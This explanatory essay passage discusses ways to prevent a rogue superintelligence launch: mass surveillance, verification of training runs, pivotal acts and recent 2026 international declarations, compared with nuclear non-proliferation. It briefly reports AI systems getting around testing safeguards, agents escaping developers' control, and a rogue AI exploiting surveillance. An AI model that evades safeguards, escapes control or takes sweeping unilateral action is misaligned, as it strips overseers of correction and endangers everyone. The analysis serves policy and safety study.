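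Bostrom illustrates what complete policing might involve with a "high-tech panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send encrypted recordings to a computer system. AI checks the recordings for suspicious activity, such as particular hand movements near particular objects. If it finds any, a human "freedom officer" reviews the recording and can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide people's identities until they are needed for an investigation. The names are plainly ironic, and Bostrom doesn't recommend that anyone build the system now.

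Bostrom calculates that the world could watch everybody for less than 1% of its GDP if watching one person for a year cost $140. With today's population of about 8.2 billion, that is roughly $1.1 trillion a year. He adds that the system might pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime.

False alarms would probably be manageable. If the AI wrongly flagged one person in a million each day, officers worldwide would have to check about 8,000 false alarms a day. At one in a thousand, they would have to check 8 million, which would require an enormous staff, though still a small fraction of the world's police.

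The harder problem is recognizing a launch. Someone making a bomb has to handle unusual materials, but someone launching a superintelligence may only have to type a sentence, and may look like an office worker. Surveillance would have to cover every screen and identify the purpose of each program. AI agents can also start other AI agents, and tags worn by people wouldn't monitor them.

Bengio has objected that a government with this much power would probably use it to stay in power, whatever its original purpose. It could identify opponents before they organized, so citizens might never be able to remove it, and the tyranny could last as long as the danger from superintelligence, or longer. A supporter might answer that even a bad government is better than extinction, which is true if those are the only choices. But a government can't show in advance that they are, and a would-be dictator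 would have a reason to claim it even if it were false.

Surveillance could also leave the most dangerous people unwatched. The officials who ran the system would probably have the strongest AI in the world and face no journalists or whistleblowers who could report their mistakes or stop them from carelessly launching a superintelligence. A rogue AI that got into the surveillance system would also have detailed information on everyone who might oppose it.

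### Checking less and learning enough

Some researchers hope to inspect computers much as a sniffer dog checks a suitcase. The dog can detect explosives while everything else inside stays private.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), by the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit, proposed a way to check large training runs. Chips would occasionally store a short fingerprint of the weights they were working on. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would collect fingerprints from a random sample of chips. The inspectors would then rerun small parts of the training in a secure place. If the results matched, they would know roughly how much computation the developer had used, and for what, without taking a copy of the model. Scher and colleagues include a similar check in their treaty, along with less private methods such as on-site inspectors.

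This would intrude on far fewer people than making everyone wear a camera, because it would apply only to the owners of large clusters. Governments could also stop sales of dangerous equipment and let people use it remotely. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a DNA-making machine. The equivalent for AI would be to let people rent powerful chips but not take them home. He says targeted measures like these give partial protection against a limited set of dangers.

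Like other chip controls, these checks would miss hidden chips and gaming cards. They would also miss anyone who downloads a finished model and gives it a murderous goal, because they only cover how models are trained. Catching that person would require monitoring what people do with models, which would invade their privacy far more. Privacy-preserving checks could therefore replace mass surveillance while a launch requires a large cluster, but probably not afterwards.

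### Acting first

In a pivotal act, whoever first has a very powerful AI uses it to prevent anyone else from launching a dangerous one. Yudkowsky's usual example, from his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, is an AI that builds microscopic machines to destroy every GPU, the kind of chip that trains most AI models. He uses the example to indicate how powerful the AI would have to be and does not recommend doing it.

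The developer would first have to build a system well ahead of all others. It would then give the system one limited task, such as disabling the world's AI chips, which the system would have to finish before anyone could react. Afterwards the developer could switch the system off or leave it running to prevent later launches. The plan appeals partly because making an AI do one job safely may be easier than giving it goals good enough to run the world. But only an extremely capable system could do the job, and nobody knows how to control such a system. If the attempt went wrong, the developer would itself have launched the first rogue superintelligence.

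The act might fail if it missed a single stockpile of chips. If it succeeded, it would disrupt hospitals, banks and power companies, which increasingly depend on the same hardware. And factories could make more chips afterwards unless someone kept watch.

Critics object that this amounts to taking over the world. Whoever can destroy every rival's computers without permission can probably do whatever else they like, and billions of people would have to trust them to stop at one act. Nuclear-armed governments might see an attack on their data centres as the start of a war. Andrew Critch, who later co-wrote the taxonomy of omnicidal futures, argued in 2022 that even planning a pivotal act is harmful, because it makes a laboratory harder to trust and gives others a reason to race or attack it. Under MAIM, a rival state would sabotage any credible plan of this kind.

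In less aggressive versions of a pivotal act, the first holder could use its system to find hidden computing clusters for treaty inspectors, repair the world's software or design tests that convince sceptical governments of the danger. An elected government acting with other countries' agreement would have a better claim than a company's chief executive to be acting for everyone, but waiting for that agreement would give up the speed that makes a pivotal act attractive.

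The objection one of Herd's readers made to his argument also applies here. A pivotal act should be possible if a surprise attack can defeat everybody, and is less necessary if no surprise attack can.

That reasoning assumes that attack and prevention are equally difficult, which is probably false. A single pathogen might kill nearly everyone, whereas disarming everyone while keeping them alive requires finding every dangerous computer and then guarding against new ones for decades. An AI could easily have enough power to kill nearly everyone but not enough power or skill to disarm them safely. The first careful owner might therefore be unable to prevent later launches, even though any later owner could cause a catastrophe. Technology also improves between the first launch and later ones, so an attacker may have weapons that the careful owner never had.

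### What governments have agreed so far

Governments have mostly issued declarations. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for compulsory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), mentions AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities.

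On 9 November, French president Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Dutch government's copy of the text, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), lists nine countries, including France, Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. The day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported six countries and ten companies. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, the declaration remains open to new signatories, which may explain some of the difference.

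The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the meeting. Any treaty like Scher and colleagues' would need the United States and China more than any other country.

The companies that signed promised to install ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. That includes the sort of testing in which OpenAI lost control of its agents, which many national laws don't cover. But the promise applies only to operations "within their control", so it doesn't cover a downloaded copy or a system that has already escaped. The signatories acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards from open models, but they don't promise to stop publishing those models. The declaration sets no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks enforcement power.

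Separately, the United States and China agreed in September to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 19 November, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They discussed superintelligence without settling on a definition. Bessent said afterwards that both leaders wanted humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). None of this is known to limit what either country may train, and the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the Shenzhen meeting. Still, these two governments would have to lead a ban, and they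 are at least discussing superintelligence.

At a summit in Barbados on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight (Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)). He can't compel anyone to agree, and the United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution.

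A year would be very fast for a treaty. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, nine years after the UN General Assembly called for an agreement to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Yet under Lifland and colleagues' forecast, even a framework that met Guterres's deadline could arrive only weeks before AI beats top experts at virtually everything.

### The record with nuclear weapons

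Nuclear non-proliferation is the nearest thing to a successful worldwide ban on a technology that could end civilization. In 1963 John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine countries have them, and Bostrom notes that no terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed to have ever had one. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties, and its inspectors monitor over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras, according to Scher and colleagues.

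The treaty has not stopped every state from building nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea left and built a bomb. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before it joined. Iraq belonged to the treaty when it ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. Inspectors discovered the programme's extent only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. They have since gained stronger powers, but the case shows that a state can hide a large project even where inspectors are looking.

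This is a good record for nuclear weapons. Suppose a ban on superintelligence did equally well and left nine countries able to launch one. If each had the 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of a rogue launch from the earlier example, the chance of catastrophe within a century would be far lower than with 1,000 capable actors, but still about 9%.

It would also be harder for a ban on superintelligence to work as well as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A country can have a nuclear bomb for decades without using it, and fear of retaliation gives it a reason not to. A superintelligence might escape while its makers were only testing it, so merely having one could lead to disaster. The nuclear treaty also offered countries help with peaceful nuclear power in exchange for giving up weapons. Scher and colleagues copy this bargain by letting members keep AI chips, but unlike reactors, those chips could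 become dangerous through software improvements alone.

The nuclear treaty's greatest advantage has been that material for a bomb is hard to make. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan ran a smuggling network that sold centrifuge technology to several countries and gave Libya a design for a bomb. Libya never built one, because it still had to enrich the uranium, and in 2003 it gave up the programme. A buyer who got the weights of a superintelligence from a similar network would need only enough computers to run them.
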